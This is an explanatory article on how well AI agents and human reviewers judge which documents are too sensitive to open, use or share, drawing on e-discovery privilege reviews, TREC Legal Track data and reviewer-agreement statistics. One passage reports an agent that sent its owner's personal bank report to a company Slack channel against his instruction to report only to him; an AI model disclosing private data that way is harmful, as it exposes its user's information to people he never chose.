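# How reliably AI models can judge which documents are too sensitive to act on or share

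## What a sensitivity check decides and how its errors are counted

In a sensitivity check, a person or program decides whether someone may read, use or share a document for a given purpose. Lawyers make these checks before they hand files to an opponent, and civil servants make them before they release records to the public. AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out tasks and use other software) now face the same decision in company mailboxes and shared drives. For example, Anthropic's Claude can manage a user's inbox, and Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*, warns against letting it send messages without the owner's approval.

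An agent might draft replies for an account manager at a manufacturer. A customer writes to ask whether the current price will still hold when the contract comes up for renewal in March. The agent searches the mailbox for the customer's name and finds the contract and last year's invoices. It also finds a memo from the manufacturer's lawyer on how well the customer's complaint about late deliveries would stand up in court, and a note to the sales staff about an unannounced 6% price rise from 1 February.

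### Opening, acting and sharing

For each of these messages, the agent decides whether to open it, whether to act on what it says, and whether to share it.

An agent must decide whether to open a message based on very little information, such as the sender, the subject line, the folder and perhaps a label. Nobody can list the files it will need in advance because, as *Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out, an agent chooses its own searches as it works. Reading a document also has effects that are hard to reverse. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, a survey of search technology for lawsuits, cite research on hindsight bias which suggests that lawyers who have seen an opponent's secret memo may be unable to think about the case as they did before, even after they give it back. Similarly, once a memo is in the text a language model is working from, it can influence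 everything the model writes next.

The agent can act on a document without revealing it. It could urge the customer to renew in January, or delay its reply until the new price takes effect. In both cases, the agent uses the figure without showing it to the customer. The sales director might be delighted by one and appalled by the other, and a rule about what may appear in outgoing mail does not settle that business judgement.

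The agent can share the price rise without attaching a file, by quoting the note, paraphrasing it, or hinting strongly about February. It can also share by accident, because email programs copy earlier messages into replies. Oard and Webber describe "hidden" e-mails, which survive only as quoted text inside other messages. If an agent forwards a thread that looks harmless, it may also send the lawyer's memo quoted at the bottom.

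A claim that a check "catches 90% of sensitive documents" means little unless the reader knows whether the check decides what to read, use or share. Most of the human evidence concerns sharing. Lawyers reviewing their own client's files are allowed to open all of them and decide only which ones to share. Their error rates are a good guide to how often an agent might send a document it shouldn't, but a poorer guide to how often it might read or use one it should have left alone.

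### Kinds of sensitivity

The lawyer's memo is privileged, meaning that the law allows a party to withhold it. Gronvall, Keeling and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms*, describe the two main protections in American law. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communication between a lawyer and a client to seek, obtain or provide legal help. Work-product protection covers material prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial, and it lets lawyers enlist non-lawyers in that preparation.

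Both protections depend on a document's context rather than on particular words. An email to the company's lawyer about lunch is not privileged, but an engineer's spreadsheet may well be if the lawyer asked for it in anticipation of a lawsuit. A reviewer has to work out the relationship between the sender and the recipient, and then whether anything has happened since to cancel the protection. Gronvall and colleagues cite a count of at least twenty-four actions and situations that can cancel it.

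The note about prices is confidential but not privileged, because it contains no legal advice. It matters only because customers and competitors do not know it yet. Company files also hold a lot of personal information, such as salaries, illnesses, home addresses and complaints about colleagues. A program can find some of this, such as telephone and bank account numbers, by its pattern, and much of the early software for detecting sensitive text worked this way. But "6% from 1 February" looks like any other line in a sales email. Its sensitivity depends on whether the company has announced it, which is a fact outside the text.

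Freedom-of-information laws give governments a further set of categories. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2019) reports that at least ninety countries have such laws. They let the public see official documents by default but exempt some information, such as material whose release would damage national security or international relations. Whether a document is released at a citizen's request or sent to a public archive as a matter of course, someone has to read it first. In the process the paper describes, a reviewer who judges a document sensitive must also record which sensitivities apply, which sentences or paragraphs they apply to, and why.

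The same paper gives an example of how a document's sensitivity can change over time. Once Britain had to negotiate its exit from the European Union, comments that officials had made years earlier could become more sensitive. The price note, by contrast, will become harmless on 1 February. A label attached to a document last year may therefore be out of date.

McDonald and colleagues sensibly treat legal privilege as one form of sensitivity, though it is unusually well defined. A court can rule on whether a memo is privileged, but no comparable authority can rule on whether an account manager would mind a customer knowing that the warehouse is short of staff.

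### The same words for a different recipient

A document's sensitivity depends on who would receive it, not only on its contents. The agent may send the price note to the sales team today but not to the customer, even though the text is the same.

The standard account of when sharing is proper is contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum put forward in 2004. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) lists the theory's five parameters: the type of data, the data subject (whom or what the information is about), the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle, which is the constraint under which the information moves, such as a promise of confidentiality or an embargo until 1 February. According to *Privacy Conductor*, a flow of information is proper only when all five conform to the norms of the context.

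Researchers can use this structure to test a model by changing one parameter at a time. In an example from *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic health condition, and someone asks about Jordan's health. The person asking is a consulting specialist, a family member, an employer, a stranger or a journalist, while everything else stays fixed, including Jordan's explicit permission to share. A filter that looks only for health information would treat all five people the same way. The researchers wrote 100 base situations for each of three parameters and filled in five values of that parameter in each situation, which gave 1,500 test cases.

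In a real case from autumn 2026, an AI agent wrote the report it was asked for but sent it to the wrong recipients. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, describes how Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up a personal "CFO" agent to write a monthly report on his own bank accounts. Mac gave it read-only access to the accounts and told it to report only to him, in a group chat named "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report to a channel called "Exec-team" in his company's Slack, the firm's internal messaging system. His head of product saw Mac's balance, savings and biggest expenses, and assumed he had meant to post the company's figures. Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all of his agents shared the same connections, so the report reached the channel without any attack.

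The agent was right to open the accounts and write the report. A check that scanned the report for bank details would have found them, but it would also have found them if the report had gone only to Mac, and blocking it then would have made the agent useless. Only a check of the report's destination could have distinguished the two cases.

Contextual integrity frames the question, but somebody still has to supply the norms needed to answer it. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls putting the theory into practice a significant challenge, partly because laws do not always match the norms people live by, and partly because asking users for their preferences may miss what the community as a whole considers proper. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people also disagree about what counts as a violation. An organisation is in a better position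 than society at large because it can write down some of its norms ("no price change goes outside the company before the announcement"), though not all of them.

*Say Something Else* points out that an agent can do more than disclose or refuse. It can work out how much information is enough for the purpose and give only that. The account manager's agent could tell the customer what the contract says about renewal prices and offer a formal quote, which answers the question without disclosing the note. But a yes-or-no decision about the note still has to be made at some point, and that is the kind of decision people have learned to measure.

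### Document review in litigation

Lawyers have measured them most. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The side that receives the demand gathers files from the people likely to hold them, removes duplicates, and has reviewers go through the rest. Oard and Webber report average review speeds of 20 to 25 documents an hour in three years of evaluation exercises.

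The reviewers decide whether each document is responsive, meaning that it falls within what the other side asked for, and whether it is privileged. Privilege is often reviewed separately and later because it takes legal expertise. McDonald and colleagues describe the usual division of labour, in which paralegals look for responsive documents and a senior lawyer decides on privilege. The party then hands over the documents that are responsive and not privileged, normally with a log of what it has held back.

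Suppose the customer sues over the late deliveries and asks for everything the manufacturer wrote about the account. The lawyer's memo is responsive and privileged, so the manufacturer withholds it. The price note, if it falls within the request, is responsive but not privileged, so the manufacturer has to produce it, perhaps under a court order that limits who may see it. A few months earlier, the agent had to keep that same note from the same customer. A lawyer's letter about the lease on an unrelated warehouse is privileged but not responsive, so nobody needs to rule on it.

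This work has been measured unusually well for two reasons. The first is that it happens between opponents. A judge wants to know how much a particular search of particular files has missed, whereas a company improving its web search wants to know whether the new version beats the old one. Oard and Webber identify this need for absolute measures as one of the things that set the field apart. The second reason is public funding. From 2006 to 2011 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a series of evaluations called the TREC Legal Track. Grossman and Cormack (2020) explain in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that these evaluations compared the results of different search methods with a gold standard, meaning the best available determination of which documents were relevant.

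The comparison with a sensitivity check needs care, however, because most of the measurement concerns responsiveness. Oard and Webber found in 2013 that technical approaches to privilege had received little attention, and Gronvall and colleagues still found little research six years later. Errors also have opposite consequences, since a responsive document that reviewers miss stays in the company, to the opponent's disadvantage, while a privileged one they miss is disclosed to the opponent. The gold standard is also a human judgement, on which trained reviewers often differ.

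### Counting the errors

Suppose the manufacturer tests a check on 10,000 documents from its mailboxes. A deciding expert, the senior person whose judgement counts as correct in the test, reads all of them and finds 300 that the agent must not send to customers. The check flags 600 documents, of which 270 are among the expert's 300 and 330 are harmless. It lets through the other 9,400, of which 30 are sensitive and 9,370 are harmless. Every measure in the table comes from these counts. The last column gives the scores of a check that never flags anything.

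| Measure | Calculation | This check | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | sensitive documents ÷ all documents | 300 / 10,000 = 3% | 3% |
| Recall | sensitive documents flagged ÷ all sensitive documents | 270 / 300 = 90% | 0% |
| Miss rate | sensitive documents let through ÷ all sensitive documents | 30 / 300 = 10% | 100% |
| Precision | sensitive documents flagged ÷ all documents flagged | 270 / 600 = 45% | undefined |
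| False-alarm rate | harmless documents flagged ÷ all harmless documents | 330 / 9,700 = 3.4% | 0% |
| Elusion | sensitive documents let through ÷ all documents let through | 30 / 9,400 = 0.32% | 300 / 10,000 = 3% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Overlap | documents that check and expert both flag ÷ documents that at least one flags | 270 / 630 = 43% | 0% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all decisions | 9,640 / 10,000 = 96.4% | 97% |

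Accuracy, in the bottom row, can be misleading because it ranks a program that flags nothing above a check that catches nine sensitive documents in ten. Harmless documents make up 97% of the collection, so a program that passes every document is right 97% of the time. Accuracy can also mislead when both programs flag documents. In an article on measures for document review, Dimm gives the example of two algorithms with accuracies of 98.2% and 98.6% on the same task, where the first required ten times as much review as the second to reach 75% recall.

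Recall and precision are more informative, but raising one usually lowers the other. A check that flags every document has perfect recall, but its precision falls to the prevalence, here 3%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, rewards a balance between them. This is convenient for ranking systems but risky for choosing a sensitivity check, because F1 gives recall and precision equal weight. A check with 90% recall and 45% precision has an F1 of 0.60, as does one with 45% recall and 90% precision, but the first lets through 30 sensitive documents and the second lets through 165.

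The false-alarm rate and precision both reflect the 330 harmless documents that the check flags, but they leave very different impressions. Those documents make up only about 3% of all 9,700 harmless documents, yet more than half of the 600 flagged documents that someone has to look through. Overlap, also known as the Jaccard index, is most useful when there is no deciding expert and the aim is only to measure how far two reviewers agree.

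Elusion is easier to estimate than recall. One draws a random sample from the documents that the check let through and counts the sensitive ones, whereas recall requires an estimate of how many sensitive documents exist in the whole collection. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn against the common assumption that 3% elusion means 97% recall. The last column of the table is a counterexample, with 3% elusion and zero recall. In their own example, a review of a million documents, 100,000 of them responsive, marks 100,000 as responsive, 55% of them correctly. Elusion is only 5%, but 5% of the 900,000 discarded documents is 45,000, so the review has found 55,000 of the responsive documents, a recall of 55%.

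Elusion also depends heavily on what is in the collection, as Oard and Webber point out. If the manufacturer's 10,000 documents are joined by 90,000 harmless newsletters and delivery notices that the check easily passes, elusion drops from 0.32% to 0.03%, the false-alarm rate drops from 3.4% to 0.33%, and accuracy rises to 99.6%. The check is no better, since the same 30 sensitive documents still get through, and recall and precision are unchanged.

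The figures also depend on what counts as one document. Lawyers usually treat an email and its attachments as a single unit, and a one-line reply may be impossible to judge without the message it answers. Unless testers first remove copies, they could credit a check dozens of times for recognising one widely circulated memo. In the collection of Enron emails that the TREC Legal Track used, the organisers classed 63% of the messages as duplicates.

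Finally, a recall figure may describe one stage of a process or the whole of it. When a keyword search picks out documents for a reviewer to read, the reviewer never sees the ones it misses, so the recall of the whole process is the search's recall multiplied by the reviewer's. Grossman and Cormack expect a competent human reviewer to identify at most about 70% of the responsive documents they read. If the search also finds only 70%, the whole process finds at most about 49%. A third stage at 70% lowers that to about 34%. The same arithmetic applies when an agent uses a cheaper filter to choose which documents a careful model reads.

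## Setting the standard: how far trained reviewers disagree

The 90% recall in the 10,000-document test depended on one deciding expert's list of sensitive documents. Another expert might have listed 200 documents, or 450, instead of 300, and the recall would have changed even with the same check. A company can only score a sensitivity check against someone's judgement, so it has to choose whose to use. It also needs to know how much the judgements would differ if the same person, or an equally qualified colleague, reviewed the documents again.

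For privilege, the fullest public measurement of this dates from 2010.

### The privilege task of 2010

*Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2010) reports a privilege review that the organisers added that year to their usual searches for responsive documents. The documents were Enron emails that a federal regulator had gathered while investigating the American energy company's collapse. Without duplicates, the collection had 455,449 messages and 230,143 attachments. The task, topic 304, was to find every message that a party could withhold as attorney-client privileged, as work product or under any other protection, whether or not it was responsive to a request.

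A lawyer named Michael Roman Geske served as the deciding expert. Each team could use up to ten hours of his time to learn what he regarded as privileged. Only two teams took part. Backstop, working with the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, submitted four sets of answers, and the discovery firm Integreon submitted one. Each set labelled all 455,449 messages as privileged or not. Integreon flagged 2,961 messages as privileged, the broadest Backstop–Cleary set flagged 54,927, and only 568 were flagged in all five sets.

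The organisers drew a sample of 6,766 messages to find out who was right. About half came from the 57,216 that at least one set had flagged, and the rest from the 398,233 that none had. A commercial document-review company then read the sample, following its normal procedures. Its reviewers had detailed written guidelines and a call with Geske before they began, and they could email questions as they worked. They counted a message as privileged if the email or any of its attachments was. This was a reasonable imitation of first-pass review in a real case, though the reviewers arguably had more guidance than usual.

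The organisers also put 703 of the messages into the pile twice. The company gave the same answer both times for 612 of them, or 87.1%, but 557 of those were messages it judged "not privileged" both times. Agreement was much lower on the 146 messages it judged privileged at least once. It judged only 55 of these privileged both times, an overlap of 37.7%, and changed its answer on the other 91.

One company made both sets of judgements, and Cormack and colleagues say the same person may have made both in some cases. The 37.7% therefore measures how well a single team, with one set of guidelines and one expert to consult, could repeat its own judgements, and two separate firms might well agree less.

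Privilege was not unusually hard to judge compared with that year's other topics. On a topic about oil and gas spills, the reviewers agreed with themselves 96.2% of the time, but the overlap was only 31.4%. Agreement, like accuracy, can be high simply because very few messages are relevant. On a topic about lobbying, agreement was lower, at 90.0%, but overlap was nearly twice as high, at 60.8%.

### What the deciding expert changed

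The teams saw the company's judgements and could appeal against any they thought wrong. The organisers sent Geske the 237 messages that the teams had appealed and 299 that they had not. Geske did not know what the reviewers had decided or which messages were appeals. His rulings reversed the reviewers' decisions on 175 of the 536 messages, about a third.

| Messages sent to the deciding expert | Number | Judgement overturned |
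|---|---|---|
| Appealed by a team | 237 | 87 (37%) |
| Not appealed, and the two judgements conflicted | 76 | 37 (49%) |
| Not appealed, judged once, flagged by at least one system | 158 | 47 (30%) |
| Not appealed, judged the same way twice | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Not appealed, judged once, flagged by no system | 45 | 2 (4%) |

The 49% is about what one would expect, since one of two conflicting judgements has to be wrong. The expert's 30% disagreement rate is more troubling, because it covers ordinary first-pass decisions that nobody had complained about, on messages that might have been privileged.

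Geske's corrections went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so the number of messages marked privileged in the sample rose from 933 to 941. A manager who compared only the totals would have concluded that the reviewers and Geske agreed.

Geske ruled on 8% of the sample, so the first-pass reviewers' judgements stood for the other 92%. In *Assessing the reliability and reusability of an E-discovery privilege test collection*, Vinjumur, Oard and Paik (2014) examined whether the resulting collection was reliable. They separated sampling error, which arises because people judged only some of the messages, from measurement error, which arises because some of those judgements differ from the expert's. Measurement error was the larger problem. Having the same reviewers label more documents, the obvious way to improve a test, would therefore reduce only the sampling error.

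Vinjumur (2018), in *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery*, concluded that the first-pass errors were too large for those judgements to be used in a test set. Vinjumur built a replacement from messages that Geske had judged personally, and resampled them to undo the bias that the appeals had introduced. That left 252 messages out of 6,766. The first-pass judgements were still good enough to train a classifier.

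### How the systems scored

Cormack and colleagues estimated from the corrected sample that the collection held 20,176 privileged messages, or 4.4% of the total (95% confidence interval: 18,427 to 21,925). Against that estimate, the five sets of answers scored as follows.

| Set of answers | Messages flagged | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backstop–Cleary, "potentially privileged", ignoring links between documents | 54,927 | 71.5% | 26.4% | 0.39 |
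| Backstop–Cleary, "potentially privileged", using those links | 42,560 | 63.3% | 30.2% | 0.41 |
| Backstop–Cleary, privileged, ignoring links | 13,737 | 27.1% | 40.2% | 0.32 |
| Backstop–Cleary, privileged, using links | 12,554 | 20.1% | 32.7% | 0.25 |
| Integreon | 2,961 | 7.2% | 49.4% | 0.13 |

The links between emails and their attachments made much less difference than the breadth of the question. The Backstop–Cleary team found about a quarter of the privileged messages when it looked for messages that were privileged, and about two-thirds when it looked for messages that might be. Even at its best recall, the team missed some 5,750 privileged messages and flagged about 40,000 that were not privileged, so lawyers would still have had to read the unflagged messages before handing them over.

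Talking to the expert did not obviously help. Integreon spent 325 minutes with Geske and read 25 documents by hand, while Backstop–Cleary spent 125 minutes with him and read 1,500. Across all 22 sets of answers in that year's four topics, F1 had a correlation of 0.72 with the number of documents a team had read, but only 0.20 with the time it spent consulting the expert, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a group. Teams differed in many other ways, so these correlations do not prove that reading documents helps more than consulting the expert. They do fit the results of giving reviewers better instructions, discussed below.

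### Turning overlap into a score

The reviewers who supplied most of the labels sometimes disagreed, so they too would have scored an F1 below 1 if measured against each other. Their overlap can be converted into that F1, which is a fairer standard for judging a score of 0.41 than a perfect 1.

Call the number of documents that both judgements flag *a*, and the number that only one of them flags *d*. The overlap is

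J = a / (a + d).

Now treat one judgement as the truth and score the other against it, as if it came from a machine. The documents that both flag are the correct hits, and the *d* conflicts are its misses and false alarms together, so

F1 = 2a / (2a + d).

Since 2a + d is the same as a + (a + d), dividing top and bottom by (a + d) gives

F1 = 2J / (1 + J).

For the privilege reviewers, *a* is 55 and *d* is 91, so F1 is 110/201, or 0.55. F1 is the same whichever judgement is treated as correct, because one judgement's misses are the other's false alarms. If the 91 conflicts split evenly, recall and precision are also 55%, so a second reading by the same company would have missed 45% of the messages that the first reading called privileged.

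Cohen's kappa answers a slightly different question: how much better than chance is the agreement? Kappa subtracts the agreement one would expect from chance, Pₑ, from the agreement observed, Pₒ, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Here Pₒ is 612/703, or 0.871. If the conflicts are split evenly, each reading flags 100.5 of the 703 messages, or 14.3%. By chance, both would flag a message 2.0% of the time and both would pass it 73.5% of the time, so Pₑ is 0.755 and kappa is 0.47. If all the conflicts ran the same way, with one reading much stricter than the other, kappa would be 0.49, so assuming an even split has little effect on the result. The 87.1% agreement is therefore a little less than half of the possible improvement over chance.

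Even these figures probably overstate how much the reviewers agree. About half of the sample came from messages that some system had flagged, compared with only one in eight in the whole collection. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) examines the same distortion in an older set of judgements, where researchers had taken second opinions on most of the relevant documents but few of the irrelevant ones. Overlaps of 0.42 and 0.49 in that sample fell to 0.295 and 0.350 once the calculation covered all the documents in proportion. A similar correction would probably bring the privilege overlap below 37.7%.

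### Overlap in other reviews

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collects overlaps from several earlier studies. The table lists them alongside the privilege task and gives the equivalent F1, calculated with the formula above.

| Who judged | What they judged | Overlap | Equivalent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review company, twice | Privilege (topic 304) | 0.377 | 0.55 |
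| Original lawyers and re-review team A | Responsiveness | 0.163 | 0.28 |
| Original lawyers and re-review team B | Responsiveness | 0.158 | 0.27 |
| Retired analysts, first pairing | Relevance to a search topic | 0.295 | 0.46 |
| Retired analysts, second pairing | Relevance to a search topic | 0.350 | 0.52 |
| One archivist, twice | Records under a legal hold | 0.806 | 0.89 |
| One archivist, twice | Public records | 0.602 | 0.75 |
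| One archivist, twice | Restricted records | 0.642 | 0.78 |

The two lowest figures come from a 2010 study by Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot. Lawyers had already reviewed a company's documents for a US Justice Department request, and two more teams of professional reviewers re-reviewed a sample. Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, gives somewhat higher F1 scores for the same comparisons, 0.36 and 0.35, and 0.47 for the two new teams against each other. The kappas are between 0.15 and 0.24. By either set of figures, the company would have handed over a substantially different set of documents if another team had done the review.

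The retired analysts were experienced judges of search results, most of them formerly of the National Security Agency, and they were working on an earlier TREC collection, not reviewing documents for a lawsuit. Their figures show that lawyers are not unusually prone to disagree. Reviewers still disagree today. In a 2026 comparison run by the law firm Redgrave, the overlap between the first-pass reviewers and the deciding expert was 0.322.

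The archivist is the most interesting case because he disagreed with his own earlier judgments. Roger Christman, the senior state records archivist of Virginia, had reviewed 401,960 emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration before the state published the open ones in 2014. He decided whether each email was subject to a legal hold over the Virginia Tech shooting, then whether each of the others was a public record worth keeping, and then whether each of those records was open or restricted. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) reports that he judged 2,798 of the emails again at least two years later, without seeing his earlier answers. He contradicted himself on 901 of them and then judged those a third time.

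The senior official's two readings overlapped by 64.2% on which records were restricted, a judgement close to deciding that a document is too sensitive to share. His original review leaned towards caution. Measured against his final answers, it caught 98% of the restricted records, but a quarter of the records it restricted did not need to be. Although he was applying his own standard to his own state's records, a model that reproduced his second reading exactly would have scored an F1 of 0.78 against his first.

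### Manual review against computer-assisted review

Poor agreement between human reviewers helped make the case for using software. In 2011 Grossman and Cormack used results from the 2009 Legal Track to compare manual review with computer-assisted review, in which a person trains or steers software that sorts the documents. According to figures Cormack and Grossman repeat in the archivist paper, the first-pass reviewers averaged 59.3% recall and 31.7% precision, while two computer-assisted methods reached about 80% on both. The article did much to get such software accepted in court cases. However, its methods predate language models by a decade, and it concerned responsiveness, so it offers no evidence that software of that period could recognise privilege. The 2010 results on topic 304 suggest that it could not do so well.

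Critics argued that the reviewers were poorly trained or supervised and understood relevance differently from the expert. They also said that the winning teams had put in extraordinary effort, and that the standard favoured those teams because they could appeal against labels they disliked.

The last of these seems to me the most serious in principle, but the precision figure needs less explaining than it appears to.

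 Responsive documents were very rare in the 2009 collection, typically about 0.6% of the total. At that prevalence, a reviewer with 59% recall and 32% precision is wrongly flagging fewer than one harmless document in a hundred. Careful people make mistakes at that rate, and Cormack and Grossman make much the same point in reply to the critics: nobody has to assume that the reviewers were incompetent. (The same handful of wrong labels, left in a test set, can also badly depress a system's measured recall.)

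### Mistakes or real ambiguity

Reviewers might disagree because they make mistakes on documents that have a clear answer, or because many documents have no clear answer. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, tried to find out which, and expected to find ambiguity. For each of seven requests in the 2009 evaluation, they took up to 50 documents of each kind on which the deciding expert had overturned the first-pass reviewer, and asked whether a reasonable person could have defended either answer.

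They thought the expert was plainly right in nearly 90% of cases and plainly wrong in about 5%, and found only about 5% arguable. For a request covering the destruction of documents, a reviewer had passed over an email whose writer planned to be "shredding 'till 11am". For another covering fantasy football, a reviewer had passed over a demand for $80 in fantasy football dues. One arguable document was a message about where to store the originals of some guarantees, which relates to keeping documents, but perhaps not closely enough.

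These are embarrassing mistakes, and they show that some disagreement is plain error. Whether most disagreement is error depends on how the documents were selected. Grossman and Cormack believed that each stage of selection favoured controversial documents, which would make their 5% figure too high. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* contains the opposite criticism, that teams appealed only against judgements they considered indisputably wrong, which would make the figure too low.

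The critics have the stronger case. In 2009 teams had to justify every appeal in writing, which few people would bother to do for a close call. The expert read the justification before ruling, and 89% of appeals succeeded. In 2010 the organisers dropped the written justifications and concealed the original judgement, and the success rate across the four topics fell to 38%. Cormack and colleagues wonder whether the experts, without notes, missed important passages in long documents. Teams could also appeal more freely once they no longer had to write a justification. But the fall is so large that some of the "clear" errors of 2009 probably looked clear partly because the expert had just read an argument for one answer.

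The deciding expert was also inconsistent. Cormack judged ten of Grossman's rulings on the request about destroying documents to be wrong or arguable. Grossman, who had been the expert for that request, reviewed the ten documents again without being told what she had decided. She reached the opposite decision on three, called two arguable and made the same decision on five.

The strongest evidence of ambiguity comes from a much bigger and better-funded review, which Grossman and Cormack also helped to study. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes how experienced barristers reviewed documents for an Irish lawsuit worth about $1 billion. The barristers worked in pairs with the same briefing, and each judged a tenth of their partner's documents as a check. Partners agreed between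 56% and 97% of the time. On one category of documents, one pair agreed 89% of the time and another only 56%. These are plain percentages of agreement, so the overlaps may have been much lower.

The researchers had assumed that most disagreements would be close calls. But when they asked pairs to grade documents on a four-step scale from "strongly agree" to "not relevant", the partners were at least two steps apart on a fifth of the documents in one category. Lawyers who knew the case intimately disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

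Some barristers' judgments also drifted. In one group of four, a reviewer was still marking 97% of each batch relevant when the others had fallen to 15% or less, and kept doing so long after the relevant documents had run out. Harbison and colleagues, who make the best case for ambiguity, say that such a reviewer was often not strictly wrong but had come to understand relevance differently. They also found plenty of error, where reviewers had lost track of the criterion even though it was in the briefing notes.

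Webber tested whether a more detailed explanation of the standard would reduce disagreement between reviewers. Two final-year high-school students judged emails first from a one-sentence request and then from five pages of guidelines. The kappa between them barely changed, from 0.52 with the short version to 0.53 with the long one. Agreement with the official answers rose for one student and fell for the other. The students also agreed with the deciding expert better than the professional reviewers had (kappas of 0.56 and 0.64, against 0.32), although the two groups had judged different selections of documents. The experiment was small and covered a single request, but it gives some reason to doubt that writing a longer policy would fix a model's judgement. Webber suggests that people may convey what they mean better through examples.

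Facts seem to help reviewers more than definitions do. Vinjumur had six lawyers review emails for privilege with and without automatic notes, including who the correspondents were and what roles they held. With the notes, the lawyers caught significantly more of the messages that a senior attorney had judged privileged, in about the same time. They said the information about people was the most useful. So some of their misses had come from not knowing that a particular name belonged to a lawyer, which is information a company can give its reviewers.

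Christman, the archivist, agreed with himself more than separate reviewers in the other studies agreed with each other, with overlaps of 60% to 81% against 16% to 35%. If disagreement were all carelessness, a second reading by the same person should match the first no better than a stranger's would. The gap therefore suggests that much of the disagreement between people comes from their having different standards in mind. This evidence is only suggestive, because the collections differ and Christman may be more careful than most. But he also contradicted himself on hundreds of emails, and he volunteered that judging them a third time was "a challenging review", which suggests that most of them were hard.

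On balance, careless errors are common but do not account for most of the disagreement. Asking several senior lawyers whether each of the 91 conflicting messages is arguable would settle the question for privilege, but nobody has done this.

### The best score a machine can show

The dispute matters because each side implies a different limit on a machine's score.

Suppose first that every message has a right answer and that reviewers miss it only through independent slips. Let each reviewer have recall *r* and precision *p* against the truth, and let there be *T* privileged messages. Each reviewer correctly flags rT of them, and both flag r²T. Each reviewer flags rT/p messages in all. If one ignores the few harmless messages that both flag by accident, the share of one reviewer's flags that the other repeats is

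r²T ÷ (rT/p) = rp,

and for two equally good reviewers that share is also the F1 between them. The privilege reviewers' F1 was 0.55, so if *r* and *p* are equal, each is about 0.74. This agrees nicely with the 70% or so that Grossman and Cormack expect of a competent reviewer.

A perfect machine tested against one of these reviewers would score 0.74, because it would lose marks on every message where the reviewer had made a mistake. On this view, errors in the labels limit the score, and the machine may be much better than its score suggests. The company can raise the limit by having someone recheck each message on which the machine and the reviewer disagree.

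If the reviewers instead differ because the messages are open to more than one reading, there is no single correct answer for a better machine to find. A newcomer as competent as the existing reviewers would score about 0.55 against either of them, and reviewing the messages again would replace one defensible opinion with another. A machine could do better only by learning how one particular person decides, and its score would still be limited by that person's consistency, which was 0.78 for Christman on restricted records.

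In 2000 Ellen Voorhees, who studied the retired analysts' judgements, put the practical ceiling for a search system at 65% recall and 65% precision, because people agree with one another no better than that. Cormack and Grossman dispute this limit. They simulated reviews of the same collection in which software chose the documents, one analyst judged them, and another settled the cases where the software and the first analyst disagreed. Against the official answers, this process averaged 64% recall and 82% precision, compared with 57% and 69% for a single analyst reading everything. Its recall was slightly below Voorhees's ceiling, but its precision was well above it. Combining several fallible judgements removes some of the error, so agreement between two people is a poor guide to how accurate a well-organised process can be.

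Ambiguous cases are easier for a company to deal with than for a researcher, because somebody at the company is in charge. The manufacturer only needs to know whether its sales director would call a note about warehouse staffing sensitive, and it can ask her. It should also have her judge a few hundred documents, then judge them again some weeks later without seeing her first answers. The overlap between the two sets of judgments, converted to F1, gives the company a realistic target for a check on its own documents. If the director scores 0.78 against herself, a check that scores 0.75 against her has little room to improve.

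A score far above that target is suspicious. If a vendor reports an F1 of 0.95 on privilege, its product agrees with the labels much more closely than a review company agreed with itself or an archivist agreed with his own earlier decisions. The test documents may have been unusually easy, or the labels may have come from the same people or model that trained the product.

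## Keyword lists and trained classifiers

Before language models, lawyers and archivists had two kinds of software for finding sensitive documents. One searched for words on a list. The other, called a classifier, learned from documents people had already labelled and then scored new ones. Language models are now a third kind. Most of the results below date from 2017 to 2021, so they are weak evidence of what software can do now. They are still useful to anyone approving a check because they are based on millions of real decisions and show how a poor detector can get a good score.

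### Searching for lawyers' names

To build a privilege list, a legal team writes down every lawyer who has worked for the client, along with their email addresses and their firms' web domains. The team adds words and phrases that tend to accompany legal advice, such as "counsel" or "prepared at the request of counsel". A program then marks every document that contains any of these terms, and lawyers read the marked documents to decide which are privileged.

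Teams often shorten a search term to catch every ending, but this also brings in many irrelevant documents. Gronvall and colleagues point out that "priv\*" matches "private" as well as "privileged", and that a search for a lawyer called Smith also finds everyone else called Smith. Lists can also be incomplete. In one lawsuit, the same researchers found more than 100 privileged documents that a carefully vetted list had missed because nobody had added a particular law firm to it.

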